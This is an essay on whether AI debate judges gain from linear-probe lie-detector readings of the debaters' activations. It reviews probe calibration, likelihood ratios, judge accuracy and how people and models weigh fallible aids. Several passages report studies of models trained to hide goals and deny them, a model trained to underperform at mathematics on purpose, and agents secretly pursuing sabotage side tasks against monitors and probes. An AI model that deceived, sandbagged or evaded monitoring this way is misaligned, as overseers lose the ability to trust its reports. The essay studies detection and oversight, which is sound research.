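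A probe found without human labels can also track something other than truth. Contrast-consistent search looks for a direction in the activations that gives a statement and its negation opposite verdicts, without using labels for which is true. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) cites earlier work in which the method easily picked up agreement with a character's opinion, mentioned in the prompt, instead of correctness. "This supports my side" also gives opposite verdicts on a statement and its negation, so in a debate the method could find that direction instead of truth.

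Correct labels can also cause trouble if the model disagrees with them. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) objects that researchers label statements according to human knowledge, although a probe is supposed to recover what the model knows. Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, tested the difference on four models with up to 14 billion parameters. Each model answered questions about mathematics and film actors, then said whether it believed its own answer was correct. Lu trained a simple probe on whether the answers in one subject were actually correct and tested it on the other subject. In all eight comparisons, the probe gave higher scores to wrong answers that the model confidently endorsed than to right answers that it confidently rejected.

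This arguably helps with detecting lies, because a debater that sincerely believes a mistake should not look dishonest. But it can mislead a judge who treats a high reading as a sign that the claim is correct. Lu kept only cases in which the model was confident in its judgement, so the results don't show how often such conflicts arise in ordinary use.

### Training a probe for debates

The second premise fails for most probes that researchers have tested on models playing roles, at least without modification. It looks more plausible for a probe trained on debates, since probes trained on the right kind of example did well in both Jayabahu's game and Natarajan and colleagues' datasets, but nobody has shown this for debate speeches. The experiments suggest several ways to make the premise more likely to hold.

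The most important step is to train the probe on claims from both sides, labelled separately as for calibration. Every claim supports the side that made it, so the prescribed answer no longer predicts the label. But if all of Alice's claims are labelled true and all of Bob's false, the probe might learn to recognise a debater with a losing case. It would then give low readings to everything Bob says, including his admissions. The training data therefore needs true claims from the wrong side, which debates will supply in plenty, and false claims from the right side. Researchers may have to write some of these false claims and insert them into speeches, much as von Klinski and colleagues inserted answers that broke the prompt's instructions.

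Swapping the sides removes other clues. For each question, the copy that spoke first and defended Alaska should later speak first and defend Bali. Otherwise a probe could learn that the first speaker is usually right, or that a particular name in the prompt goes with the truth. Both debaters should also have the same instructions and private information, differing only in the assigned answer. Telling one debater to "defend the incorrect answer" or to deceive would give the probe another clue to which answer is true.

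The shared instructions should still vary from debate to debate. In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Noël (2026) shows how much wording can matter for probes that detect whether a model recognises that it is being tested. Noël paired each of six ways of announcing a test with each of six ways of suggesting ordinary use, producing 36 probe directions for each of ten models from the same tasks. Two directions built from the same wordings but different tasks were almost identical, with a cosine similarity of 0.9995, where 1 means the same direction. For different wordings, the average was only 0.37. When comparing models, adding more wordings made the scores much more reliable, but adding more test questions barely helped. Researchers build truth directions in the same way, so a debate probe trained under one set of instructions may be mostly a probe for those instructions.

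Choosing the right layer can help even when labelled lies are scarce. Mallen and colleagues recommend the earliest layer at which a probe gets at least 95% of its best improvement over chance across layers, measured on the kind of data it was trained on, because later layers are less predictable. This rule is easy to apply, but it doesn't replace testing the probe on false claims.

That test should use debates that were not in the probe's training data, with new questions and new instructions. Holding out random claims isn't enough, because other claims from the same debate may reveal the answer. In one of Jayabahu's tests, probes learned to tell an honest instruction from a deceptive one. Their AUROC was at least 0.989 when the test examples shared conversations with the training examples, and between 0.66 and 0.95 when both the conversations and the wordings were new. The stricter split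 also left less training data, which may explain part of the drop. Even a high score in that test would not have shown that the probes could detect lies, because the replies, which the researcher had inserted, contained none.

Researchers should report two AUROCs on the new debates. The first measures how well the probe separates true claims from false ones across both debaters, and the second measures this only within the speeches of the debater on the wrong side. A probe that has only detected which debater is on the wrong side can do well on the first but will be near chance on the second. A probe that follows the assigned answer is likely to fall below chance on the second, because it gives low readings to that debater's true admissions. If researchers retrain the probe for a new model or set of instructions, they should also report how the old probe performs, so that readers don't mistake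 a change in the probe for a change in the debaters.

The new debates could also include questions that most people get wrong but the model gets right. On these questions, a probe that follows popular belief instead of the truth would favour the wrong debater. This would expose some human simulators, but the test can only use errors that somebody has already discovered.

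## What a reading adds to the arguments

The third premise of the case for access is that a reading gives the judge information that isn't in the arguments. Even an accurate probe could fail to do this. If Alice has already quoted an official notice that expedited passports take six weeks, a low reading on Bob's claim of two weeks adds nothing to what the judge knows. The obvious test is to compare judges' accuracy on the same debates with and without readings, but no published study appears to have done this. Any estimate therefore has to be based on how accurate judges are with arguments alone and how much internal signals add to text in other kinds of lie detection.

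### How a flag changes the judge's odds

Bayes' rule gives a way to measure what a reading adds. Write the judge's view as odds, meaning the probability that Alice is defending the right answer divided by the probability that Bob is. After the judge sees the readings,

new odds = old odds × P(readings | Alice is right, transcript) / P(readings | Bob is right, transcript)

The old odds already include everything the judge learned from the debate. The fraction, called the likelihood ratio, measures what the readings add. If it equals 1, they add nothing, however accurate the probe is on its own.

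Suppose the arguments leave a judge 76% sure of Alice. The odds that Alice is right are 0.76/0.24, or about 3.2 to 1. A detector then gives one verdict on each debater. It flags 80% of debaters who defend a wrong answer and 10% of those who defend a right one, so a flag on Bob has a likelihood ratio of 0.80/0.10 = 8. The odds rise to about 25 to 1, and the judge should be 96% sure of Alice. A flag on Alice would divide the odds by 8 instead.

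| Sure of Alice after the arguments | After a flag on Bob | After a flag on Alice |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 89% | 11% |
| 76% | 96% | 28% |
| 88% | 98% | 48% |
| 99% | 99.9% | 93% |

The same flag on Bob moves an undecided judge by 39 points and a nearly certain one by less than one point.

Once the judge has seen the flag on Bob, Alice's clean reading may add no evidence, because both debaters run on the same weights and so share the same mistaken beliefs. Suppose that every false flag occurs because the model believes the wrong answer, which happens in 10% of debates. Whenever the detector wrongly flags the debater with the right answer, it then leaves the opponent unflagged, because the opponent's claims match the model's mistake. Alice's clean reading is therefore certain whichever debater is right, and the judge should stay at 96%. If the judge instead treated the two readings as independent,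 the clean reading would multiply the odds by 4.5, because the detector leaves 90% of right-side debaters unflagged but only 20% of wrong-side ones. That would take the odds to 114 to 1 and the judge to 99%.

Other shared errors have the opposite effect. If a heated topic makes the probe flag everyone, a clean reading on Alice helps rule out the topic as the cause of a flag on her opponent, and treating the two readings as independent understates the evidence. Researchers would therefore have to measure the error rates for pairs of readings directly.

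The accuracy a judge could expect over many debates is also lower than the 96%. In the example with mistaken beliefs, the detector flags the debater who is wrong in 80% of debates, the debater who is right in 10%, and neither in the other 10%. A judge who weighs the flags correctly follows every flag and relies on the arguments when there is none. That judge's accuracy is 80% plus 76% of the last 10%, or about 88%. A judge who ignored the arguments and tossed a coin when there was no flag would reach 85%, so with a detector this good, the arguments add less than three percentage points.

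These figures assume that the detector works equally well regardless of what the arguments revealed. Suppose Alice exposes the falsehood in 60 of 100 debates and fails to in the other 40. A detector that catches every lie in the first group and half of those in the second has an 80% true positive rate overall. But in the 40 debates where the judge needs help, a flag has a ratio of 5 instead of 8, even if false positives are no more common there. The overall error rates would therefore overstate the detector's value to the judge.

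### What the even chance contributes

Because sides are assigned, the judge knows before anyone speaks that exactly one of the two debaters is defending the wrong answer. The odds for each debater therefore start at 1 to 1, and a flag with a likelihood ratio of 8 is enough on its own to make it 89% likely that the flagged debater is the one. A company that monitors a model for lies in ordinary use has no such guarantee. If one reply in a thousand were a lie, a reply with the same flag would still have less than a 1% chance of being a lie.

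But the even chance applies only to the answers that the debaters defend, not to each claim they make. Bob can argue for Bali with nine true claims and one false one, and the judge doesn't know in advance what share of his claims are true. The risk of a false flag also grows with the number of claims. If a detector wrongly flags 5% of honest claims and its errors are independent, Alice can make ten honest claims and still have a 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, chance of getting at least one flag.

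Now suppose Bob makes eight true claims and two false ones, and the detector catches 80% of false claims. He gets at least one flag 97% of the time, compared with 40% for a debater whose ten claims are all true, so having a flag is only about 2.4 times as likely for Bob. A flag on a particular claim is more informative about that claim, because it is 16 times as likely if the claim is false (0.80/0.05). The judge gains most by asking which claim has the flag and whether the debater's case depends on it. A flag on Bob's passport figure matters much more than one on his description of the beaches.

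### What judges achieve with arguments alone

The 76% in the example comes from an early experiment. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) gave two copies of a model a science-fiction story that the judge could not read, and assigned them opposite answers to a question about it. Over three rounds, each debater wrote up to 150 words at a time and could quote the story.

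| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| Person | 60% | 78% | 88% |

A model judge that could read the story reached 92.5%, about 17 points above what judges achieved with the debates, and further evidence could help close that gap. The judges' one aid besides the arguments was a tool that marked a quotation as verified if it matched the story word for word, and model judges were instructed to trust only verified quotations. Like a probe reading, the mark comes from outside the debate, but it is much easier to interpret because anyone with the story can check it. It also already covers many of the claims a probe might help with.

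Khan and colleagues also found that more persuasive debaters made judges more accurate, because persuasive skill helped the side with the right answer more. When a single consultant argued without an opponent, greater persuasiveness made judges less accurate. If this holds for current models, judges would make fewer errors that readings could correct as debaters improved. But the debaters in that study were models such as GPT-4-Turbo, and the judges' only disadvantage was that they couldn't see a text the debaters could quote.

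Newer experiments test judges that are less capable than the debaters, rather than less informed. Elasky and colleagues had weaker models judge stronger ones on programming problems and visual logic puzzles, and the judges could see the whole problem. Debate beat consultancy for three of five pairs of models, by 7 to 16 points on macro-F1, a score that gives equal weight to spotting right and wrong solutions. One of these pairs was Gemini 3.1 Pro judged by Gemini 3 Flash. Most of the improvement came from judges accepting fewer wrong solutions. All of the improvement came from the critic's first statement, and later rebuttals made no measurable difference.

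On the three pairs that benefited, judges who had read the critic's view were within three points of the critic's own score. The critic in that format openly gives its own view, so a reading of its belief would mostly repeat its statement. Assigning sides removes this information, because Bob has to defend Bali whatever he believes, and a probe would then be used to recover it. An experiment on readings should therefore include the simpler alternative of letting the second debater choose its side.

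In the two pairs that did not benefit, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, so even a probe that read the critic's beliefs perfectly would add little. The judges in those pairs were also much less likely to check a solution for themselves once a critic had spoken, so more evidence might not have helped them.

People judging unfamiliar topics seem to have the most room for improvement. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued assigned sides on little-known scientific and technological developments, such as the safety of mirror life. By design, about half of the human judges started with a mistaken view of the general topic. Debate raised the human judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy left it at about 50%. For a judge who is 57.6% sure, a flag with a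 likelihood ratio of 8 would raise that to about 92%. Model judges in the same study were much more accurate to begin with. When they were given no instructions about prior beliefs, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4% and lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85.3% to 79.0%, although the drop could be chance.

### Signs of belief in the text

Debaters may write differently when they argue against their own view. If judges can notice the difference, part of what a probe measures is already in the transcript. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, looked for such a difference in debates on questions with no agreed answer, most of them moral dilemmas. They asked four models each question five times, reworded it, and kept the 145 questions on which no model changed its view after the rewording. The models then debated each other from both sides, with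 Claude 3.5 Haiku as the judge.

All four models were more persuasive when they defended what they believed. This could be because lying is harder than telling the truth, but the judge's own views could also explain it. The judge picked the same answer in about 84% of repeated simultaneous debates on a question, whoever was arguing, which suggests that it had views of its own. If those views often matched the debaters', a debater defending its own belief would often have been arguing for what the judge already thought.

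Carro and colleagues then gave GPT-5 pairs of arguments by the same model on the same question, one for the side the model believed and one for the other. GPT-5 tended to rate the argument against the model's belief as clearer and more relevant. These arguments also cited more evidence and attacked the opponent more. So arguments do differ depending on whether the model believes them, but a judge who rewards careful, well-supported writing may favour the debater that doesn't believe its own case. GPT-5 rated the arguments' quality and wasn't asked to guess which side the model believed, so the study doesn't show how well a judge who knew about these differences could use them. The questions had no right answers, so the study couldn't measure judges' accuracy either.

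EleutherAI's team noticed another possible trace of lying during the lie-detection contest of July 2026. Models that had to deny something true often did so at once, while models that had to assert something false sometimes hedged for a while first. The team calls this evidence anecdotal. If such habits are common, a judge model could learn them from examples, and the probe reading would add less.

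### Adding internal signals to a text judge

Cadenza Labs' *Aletheia's Quest* (2026), a contest with separate tracks for black-box and white-box detectors, offers the closest measurement of what internal signals add to a good reading of the text. Detectors in both tracks could use a small trusted model, Qwen 3.5 9B, to judge conversations with suspect models of 27 to 120 billion parameters.

EleutherAI's text-only method relied on the trusted model's own answer to the question. The trusted model also rewrote the suspect's reply as a list of factual claims before judging whether the reply was honest. The team's white-box entry was the same method with two additions. The first asked the suspect model to audit its own conversation as if it were someone else's, and measured how strongly it favored "no" over "yes" when asked whether the reply was accurate and honest. The second was a linear probe,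 which the team used only for conversations that involved tools and contained no claims the trusted model could check.

The table gives AUROCs on the contest's two validation sets, Iris and Notus.

| Validation set and suspect model | Text only | Text plus internal signals |
|---|---|---|
| Iris, Nemotron | 0.976 | 0.987 |
| Iris, Qwen | 0.967 | 0.992 |
| Iris, Gemma | 0.956 | 0.983 |
| Notus, Nemotron | 0.923 | 0.905 |
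| Notus, Qwen | 0.872 | 0.932 |
| Notus, Gemma | 0.859 | 0.871 |
| Mean | 0.926 | 0.945 |

The internal signals removed about a quarter of the remaining ranking errors on average, but they made the detector worse in one of the six cases. Balanced accuracy rose from 0.832 to 0.890. The rival team that overtook EleutherAI on the last day had a similar gap, scoring about 0.95 with text and 0.97 with internal access. Most of EleutherAI's improvement probably came from the self-audit, since the probe applied to only some conversations. A debate system could get much the same signal by asking the debater a question instead of probing its activations.

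The text-only score is hard to beat, but text may not work as well in debate. EleutherAI suspects that text did so well partly because most of the lies were about facts about the world that the trusted model also knew. To test this, the team asked Gemma 3 27B several hundred trivia questions and kept 60 that it always answered correctly and 60 that it always got wrong. They paired every question with the same reply, in which the model said it didn't know the answer. This was a lie for the first 60 questions and honest for the rest. The wording couldn't distinguish lies from honest replies, but three judge models still had AUROCs between 0.66 and 0.76.

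The judges seem to have used their own knowledge as a proxy for Gemma's. Whether Qwen 3.5 9B could answer a question predicted whether Gemma was lying with an AUROC of about 0.82. When questions were grouped by whether the judge knew the answer, the judges' success within groups was indistinguishable from chance. The proxy fails on questions the judge can't answer, so a reading can add more there than the contest's averages suggest.

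Probes failed more dramatically than text judges in the contest. All five linear probes that EleutherAI examined afterwards reversed their rankings on at least one unfamiliar dataset, possibly for reasons like those behind the reversals in the previous section. A reversed probe does more damage than an uninformative one. Suppose the earlier detector's flag rates are swapped in a new kind of debate, so that it flags 10% of debaters on the wrong side and 80% of those on the right side. If it flags Bob, a judge who trusts the old rates will be 96% sure that Alice is right, when the correct figure is 28%.

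### The same words from different models

Even if probes add little to text on average, there could be some cases in which only the activations are informative. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) found that probes matched medium-sized text monitors with a tiny fraction of the compute, but left open whether they could detect anything that could not be detected from text. Saving compute matters less in a debate, where the judge reads the arguments anyway.

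Hollinsworth and colleagues found clear examples of a probe reading adding information that the text lacks. They tested two models that deny having the same hidden goal, one lying and the other honest. A reader can't tell the lie from the honest denial using the text alone, so the text's likelihood ratio is 1. Their best probe separated the two with an AUROC of 0.995.

The two debaters in a debate share their weights, so another of Hollinsworth and colleagues' models is a closer match than this example. They trained it to steer customers on an "enterprise" tier towards a fictional company called Bird Labs and to deny doing so, while behaving normally for free-tier customers. Only the system prompt indicated which tier applied. On the enterprise tier, the probe caught 94% of false denials and wrongly flagged 2% of honest ones, a ratio of 47. On the free tier, it flagged 2% of denials of the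 Bird Labs goal and 2% of honest denials, so a flag carried no information. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the character the model plays for free customers may not believe it has the goal. An instruction to argue for Bali could similarly remove the difference that the probe relies on, without any change to the weights.

Hollinsworth and colleagues also tested models developed in China on 90 politically sensitive questions, on which these models often repeat the government's position. Every type of probe separated the false answers from truthful ones with an AUROC of at least 0.98, except on the smallest model. They imagine a supervisor who has access only to models with the same censorship, which would not flag the false answers. A debate judge trained on much the same data as the debaters could have similar blind spots. But a judge from another developer could have recognised the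 false answers without a probe, since Claude Haiku 4.5, which labelled the answers in this test, did so by reading them.

In ordinary monitoring, probes and text monitors are closer in performance. In one set of tests where AI agents secretly worked on a side task, the best probe had an AUROC of 0.987 and the best text monitor 0.977. The text monitors saw the agents' actions but not their private reasoning. A small difference in AUROC can still matter with a strict threshold. On the largest Qwen3.5 model, when both methods wrongly flagged only 1% of innocent steps, a probe caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the later steps in the sabotage runs than a monitor based on Kimi K3. A flag from the probe would therefore carry a considerably higher likelihood ratio than a flag from the monitor.

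These tests compare a probe with a text monitor, but a debate judge needs to know how much a probe adds to the text. Hollinsworth and colleagues describe earlier comparisons as mixed. They cite a 2025 study by Parrack and colleagues among the work favourable to probes, and another study in which white-box tools gave an AI auditor no measurable benefit. Hollinsworth and colleagues' own probe-free baseline matched the probes on hidden goals. It was also nearly perfect at detecting when a leaked answer key had made a larger model abandon the answer it gave under neutral conditions.

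### Lies that come from training

The likelihood ratio also depends on how the debater came to argue for the wrong answer. Cooney and colleagues tested four detectors on 31 models instructed to lie and on models that had learned in training to hide something. The median balanced accuracy of a standard deception probe fell from 0.85 on the first group to 0.52 on the second. At 0.52, a detector flags lies only four percentage points more often than honest answers. A method that uses the model's yes-or-no answers to unrelated questions fell from 0.85 to 0.50. The "did you lie?" probe lost less accuracy, as described earlier.

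The standard probe's AUROC fell less, from 0.91 to 0.75, which suggests that much of the damage came from a threshold that no longer suited the model. A judge might recover some of the lost information from recalibrated scores, but could not from flags alone.

The most accurate detector on the trained models was GPT-5.5 Pro reading their private reasoning, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82. The comparison favours GPT-5.5 Pro, because Cooney and colleagues kept only examples in which the hidden belief was visible in that reasoning. Still, where debaters reason in words before they speak, an experiment on probe readings would also have to test showing the judge that reasoning as an alternative.

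Results from four months later are more encouraging. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained larger probes on about 150,000 examples and tested them on seven of the same kinds of trained models and the Bird Labs model. The AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997 on five of the eight, but only 0.63 on a model trained to deliberately do badly at mathematics. They found signs that this model often did not represent itself as having that goal when asked, in which case the probe had no false belief to detect.

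Correcting a probe's error rate can change the weight of a clean reading more than the weight of a flag, as it did for the calibration error described earlier in the probe from *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*. At a true positive rate of 96% and a false positive rate of 1%, a flag multiplies the odds of a lie by 96, and a clean reading divides them by about 25. At the corrected true positive rate of 73%, a flag multiplies the odds by 73, but a clean reading divides them by less than 4. A judge who relied on the original figure would have been far too ready to believe unflagged claims.

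Cooney and colleagues distinguish two hopes for lie detectors. The "strong hope" is that a detector can support confident claims about what a model believes, and they think current methods are far from this. The "weak hope" is that a detector can be one useful source of evidence among several. A debate judge needs only the weak hope to hold, because the arguments supply other evidence. But the judge still needs to know the detector's error rates, at least roughly, to work out how far a reading should shift the odds.

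### Where readings should help most

A reading should add most when a debater makes a false claim that it internally represents as false, and neither the judge nor the opponent can check it. Suppose Bob says that a passport office confirmed the two-week figure by phone. Alice can deny that the call took place, but she would deny it whether or not it did, since she has to defend Alaska. The arguments alone therefore give the judge little reason to believe one debater over the other. A neutral copy of the model can't help, because it has no information about any call. If Bob invented the call, his activations may be the only evidence of that.

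Readings may also help with long technical arguments. Alice may know that one of Bob's twenty steps is wrong but lack the space to show why. If the probe flagged that step, the judge would know where to look and could ask for an explanation. Even a modest likelihood ratio is useful here, because the judge can check the step instead of trusting the flag.

Readings add little to the transcript when a debater can quote a source the judge trusts, when the judge already knows the relevant facts, or when debaters choose their sides and state their views openly. If the debaters cannot answer the question either, they have no knowledge for a probe to detect.

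The questions on which readings should help most are also the hardest to study, because researchers need to know the right answers to measure the benefit. Debates about a hidden story partly solve this problem, since the researchers and debaters know the answer and the judge doesn't. Researchers could record how sure judges are after reading the arguments, then measure the likelihood ratio of a flag separately for debates that left them unsure or wrong.

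## How judges weigh a lie detector's output

The fourth premise of the case for access is that the judge gives a reading as much weight as its error rates justify. The closest evidence comes from people and models given other fallible aids, such as fact-checkers, lie-detection software and brain scans. Some relied too heavily on the aid, and others largely ignored it.

### A debate judge with a limited fact-checker

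One debate experiment let the judge ask a fact-checker a few questions. The experimenter had Claude Opus 4.6 write page-long descriptions of three fictional worlds, then produced 106 questions about them, each with a correct answer and a plausible wrong one. One question was whether a blockade had strengthened or weakened a state's economy relative to its rival's. Two copies of Llama 3.3 70B, which could both read the description, argued for opposite answers over three rounds.

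The judge was either another copy of that model or the much weaker Llama 3 8B, and it saw only the transcript. Before deciding, it could ask an "oracle" whether the description supported a particular assertion. The oracle was another copy of the 70B model with access to the description, and it was supposed to reply "yes", "no" or "not addressed". The table shows how often the dishonest debater won.

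| Judge | No questions | 1 question | 2 questions | 5 questions | 20 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.9% | 8.8% | 9.4% | 5.3% | 0.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 18.6% | 21.4% | 26.1% | 23.0% | not tested |

Both judges did worse with one, two or five questions than with none. Some of the differences could be due to chance, but the larger judge went from about 6 wrong decisions in 318 debates with no questions to 28 with one. The 20-question test covered only 39 debates, too few to show that 20 questions are better than none.

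The experimenter then read the debates that a judge had decided correctly without questions and wrongly with them. In about 60% of the larger judge's cases, the judge had asked about a true or roughly true statement by the honest debater, and the oracle had called it false. For example, the judge asked whether the text stated that one party had paid a penalty "without dispute". The text mentioned the payment but not a dispute, so the oracle should have answered "not addressed", but it answered "no". In about 80% of the smaller judge's cases, the judge had asked about a true but irrelevant statement by the dishonest debater, received a "yes", and concluded that this debater had the better case.

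So the harm came partly from the oracle's errors and partly from correct answers that the judge misused. In both cases the judge seems to have treated the answer to one small question as a verdict on the whole debate.

Probe readings could cause the same mistakes. Bob will make many true claims while defending Bali, and a good probe will give them high readings. A judge like the smaller Llama might then favour him because he described the beaches accurately. One advantage of readings over the oracle is that the judge doesn't have to decide which claims to check, as long as every claim has a reading.

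### People's reluctance to accuse

People often give a lie detector too little weight, especially when it labels a statement a lie. For *Lie detection algorithms disrupt the social dynamics of accusation behavior* (2024), von Schenk, Klockmann and colleagues paid people to write one true and one false statement about their weekend plans, with a £2 bonus if a reader believed the statement. They trained a classifier on the text, which caught 81% of the lies but also flagged 47% of the true statements, for an accuracy of 67%.

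Another 2,040 people each judged one statement, earning £0.50 if they were right. They knew that half the statements were lies and that accusing an author could cost that person the bonus. One group judged without the algorithm, one always saw its verdict, one could buy the verdict for £0.05, and one could ask to buy it but never received it.

| Group | Accused the author | Accused when the algorithm said "lie" | Accused when it said "truth" | Accuracy |
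|---|---|---|---|---|
| No algorithm | 19% | – | – | 46% |
| Always saw the verdict | 30% | 40% | 13% | 56% |
| Could buy the verdict | 32% | 85% of buyers | 6% of buyers | 51% |
| Asked to buy, never received it, or didn't ask | 23% | – | – | 48% |

People who always saw the verdict improved by ten percentage points, but they would have gained about ten more by always following it. Their caution was partly reasonable, because the error rates imply that a "truth" verdict was right about 73% of the time and a "lie" verdict only 63%. But people without the algorithm did no better than chance, so following both kinds of verdict would still have been the best policy.

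Only 31% of those who could buy the verdict did so, and they followed it 88% of the time. Buyers don't seem to have been more suspicious to begin with. People who asked for the verdict but never received it made accusations only slightly more often than those who didn't ask, and the difference could be chance. Von Schenk and colleagues calculate that the group that always saw the verdict behaved as if the roughly 70% who would not have asked for it had ignored it completely. If debate judges could request probe readings, a few might similarly follow them almost automatically, while many might never request them.

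Other studies also found that people underuse these tools. In *How human judgment impairs automated deception detection performance* (Kleinberg and Verschuere, 2020), people could overrule or adjust an automated detector's verdicts on answers about personal plans, and their involvement made its performance worse. PsyPost's *Humans actively undermine AI lie detectors* reports a study by Loconte and colleagues in which people wrongly rejected an AI system's judgements when it classified someone as lying with high confidence. The task was hypothetical, and participants were not paid for accuracy.

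People should be somewhat less reluctant to accuse someone of lying in a debate, because the judge has to decide against one debater anyway and a language model doesn't lose a bonus when it is accused. But they may still trust their own reading of the arguments over a score, even when the score is more accurate.

### Mock jurors and brain scans

Jurors may make the opposite mistake when a lie detector seems to reveal what is happening inside the speaker's head. McCabe, Castel and Rhodes (2011), in *The Influence of fMRI Lie Detection Evidence on Juror Decision‐Making*, tested this with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks changes in brain activity. They gave 330 students a two-page summary of the trial of a man charged with killing his estranged wife and her lover. In one version, an expert testified that frontal areas of the man's brain were more active when he denied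 the killings than when he answered other questions truthfully. Other versions included evidence from a polygraph or from a camera that measured facial temperature, or no lie detection evidence.

*Brain scans could influence jurors more than other forms of evidence* (Jarrett, 2011) reports that 76% of students who read about the brain scan considered the man guilty, compared with 47% to 53% of those who read the other versions. When the expert's testimony included a warning that the technology was unreliable, guilty verdicts fell to about the same level as without the scan.

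The scan's influence doesn't seem to have come from better evidence of its accuracy. *The Influence of fMRI Lie Detection Evidence on Jury Decision Making* (Smethurst, Wilson and Collins, 2015) reprints the testimony from its own use of the case. The brain-scan and polygraph versions are almost identical apart from the kind of measurement, and neither gives an error rate. A judge might likewise trust a score from a debater's activations more than an equally accurate score based on text.

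A later experiment by Smethurst and colleagues with 32 students makes this less certain. Initially, 33% of those who read about the brain scan chose a guilty verdict, compared with 64% for the polygraph and 44% for no lie detection. With so few people, those differences could easily be chance. After group discussion, the guilty rates were 17% for the scan and 73% for the polygraph, but people in the same group shared a verdict, so this is weaker evidence than 32 independent verdicts would be.

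*Neuroimages as evidence in a mens rea defense* (2011) reports four experiments on cases in which lawyers argued that a disorder had affected the defendant's state of mind. Adding brain images to spoken testimony about neuroscience had no detectable further effect on jurors' judgements. The evidence was about a disorder and not about lying, but it gives some reason to think that showing judges a picture of a debater's activations alongside a plain number would have little further effect on them.

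### Model judges and auditors

Language models can give a score too much weight even when it contains no information. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) asked eight models to rate 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5. In one condition, the prompt said that the text was a revision and gave an earlier score, chosen at random from below 4. Seven of the eight models gave lower ratings on average than when the prompt included neither detail, with drops ranging from 0.03 points for Llama 3.3 70B to 0.71 for Claude 4.5 Sonnet. Llama 3.1 8B showed no clear change.

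The models had no information showing that the scores were random, so some adjustment was reasonable. The attempt number added to the prompt may also have contributed. More worryingly, in a closer test, GPT-4.1's average rating of one piece of creative writing fell from 5.00 to 4.36 when the prompt included an earlier score, but it made almost no difference whether that score was 1.0 or 3.9. A judge that reacted this way to probe readings would be influenced by the presence of a reading but only slightly by its value.

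Kapetanovic and colleagues also gave GPT-4.1 real marketing messages that people had sorted into three categories. On 222 messages that an older classifier had got wrong, GPT-4.1 chose the right category 21.6% of the time on its own, but only 11.3% when it saw the wrong label. On another 219, seeing a wrong label lowered its accuracy from 76.3% to 68.5%. Telling the model to disregard the earlier result removed the average loss on the second set. In a separate rating task, the same kind of instruction didn't reduce the shift in its ratings, and asking it to reason step by step increased that shift.

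Models that audit other models for hidden behaviours have a different problem, which is that they often fail to draw the correct conclusion from useful internal evidence. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B to each have a hidden behaviour, such as deferring to users who are wrong, and to avoid admitting it. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 then questioned each model and made ten guesses about its behaviour. The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat. Its best additional tool, which used another model to write varied passages for the audited model to complete, raised this to 58.0%.

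White-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models, but lowered it by about 3.5 to 4 percentage points on models trained more strongly against confessing. Hollinsworth and colleagues cite this study as a failure for white-box tools but leave out the improvement on the easiest models.

The most harmful tool altered the target's activations to make it more honest. It reduced the overall success rate to 22.3%, because altered models often reported faults they didn't have and the agent pursued these false leads. Agents explored less when they had summaries from another auditing system, questioning the target about a third as often. A debate judge could similarly concentrate on a flagged claim and neglect an unflagged one that decides the question.

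Sheshadri and colleagues didn't test truth probes, and their agent had a harder job than a debate judge has. The agent had to think of the right hypothesis, whereas a judge chooses between two answers and has debaters to explain the evidence. The researchers also expect that as agents improve, the gap between what tools reveal and what agents can use will narrow.

### Choosing between people and models

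*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* gives some reason to prefer human judges, who improved after debate while most model judges did not. The researchers also told some model judges to hold a false belief about the topic. Among these judges, debate raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 3.5% to 20.2% but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 13.1% to 8.1%. The accuracy of Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5% even without an implanted belief.

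The larger models that received no implanted belief still ended with much higher accuracy than people, because they knew more about the topics. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), model judges given personas reached 78.5% accuracy with debate on claims about COVID-19, compared with 70.1% for people. A developer might choose a model to get the most accurate verdict, or a person if it matters more that arguments can correct the judge.

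The October 2026 study suggests that debate helps most when it gives judges information they lack, and less when they have to abandon an existing belief. A probe reading is new information, so model judges might use it better than they used the arguments. But the anchoring results suggest they might also accept a wrong reading too easily. Neither debate study measured how judges weigh a score, so a developer would have to test this separately for each judge.

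Using several judges may help. In the October 2026 study, weighting people's votes by their confidence gave the best result for human judges, raising group accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. But making three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 reach a consensus lowered accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. Voting cancels out individual errors, so it may not correct an error caused by a false flag that every judge has seen. Collecting votes before showing the flag, or showing it to only some of the judges, would keep some votes independent of it.

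### Error rates, disputes and early verdicts

These studies support several ways of presenting readings, but researchers have not tested any of them with probe scores in a debate.

The first option is to show judges the probe's error rates. Von Schenk and colleagues' participants had to guess how reliable the algorithm was, and McCabe and colleagues' results changed greatly when the expert discussed reliability. But stating a number may not be enough, since people who knew that half of the statements were lies still accused only 19% of authors. The system could instead ask judges how confident they are after reading the arguments, then use the odds calculation to show how much a flag should change that confidence. Judges' stated confidence would need correction first, because in the October 2026 study, people who rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100 were right only 75% of the time.

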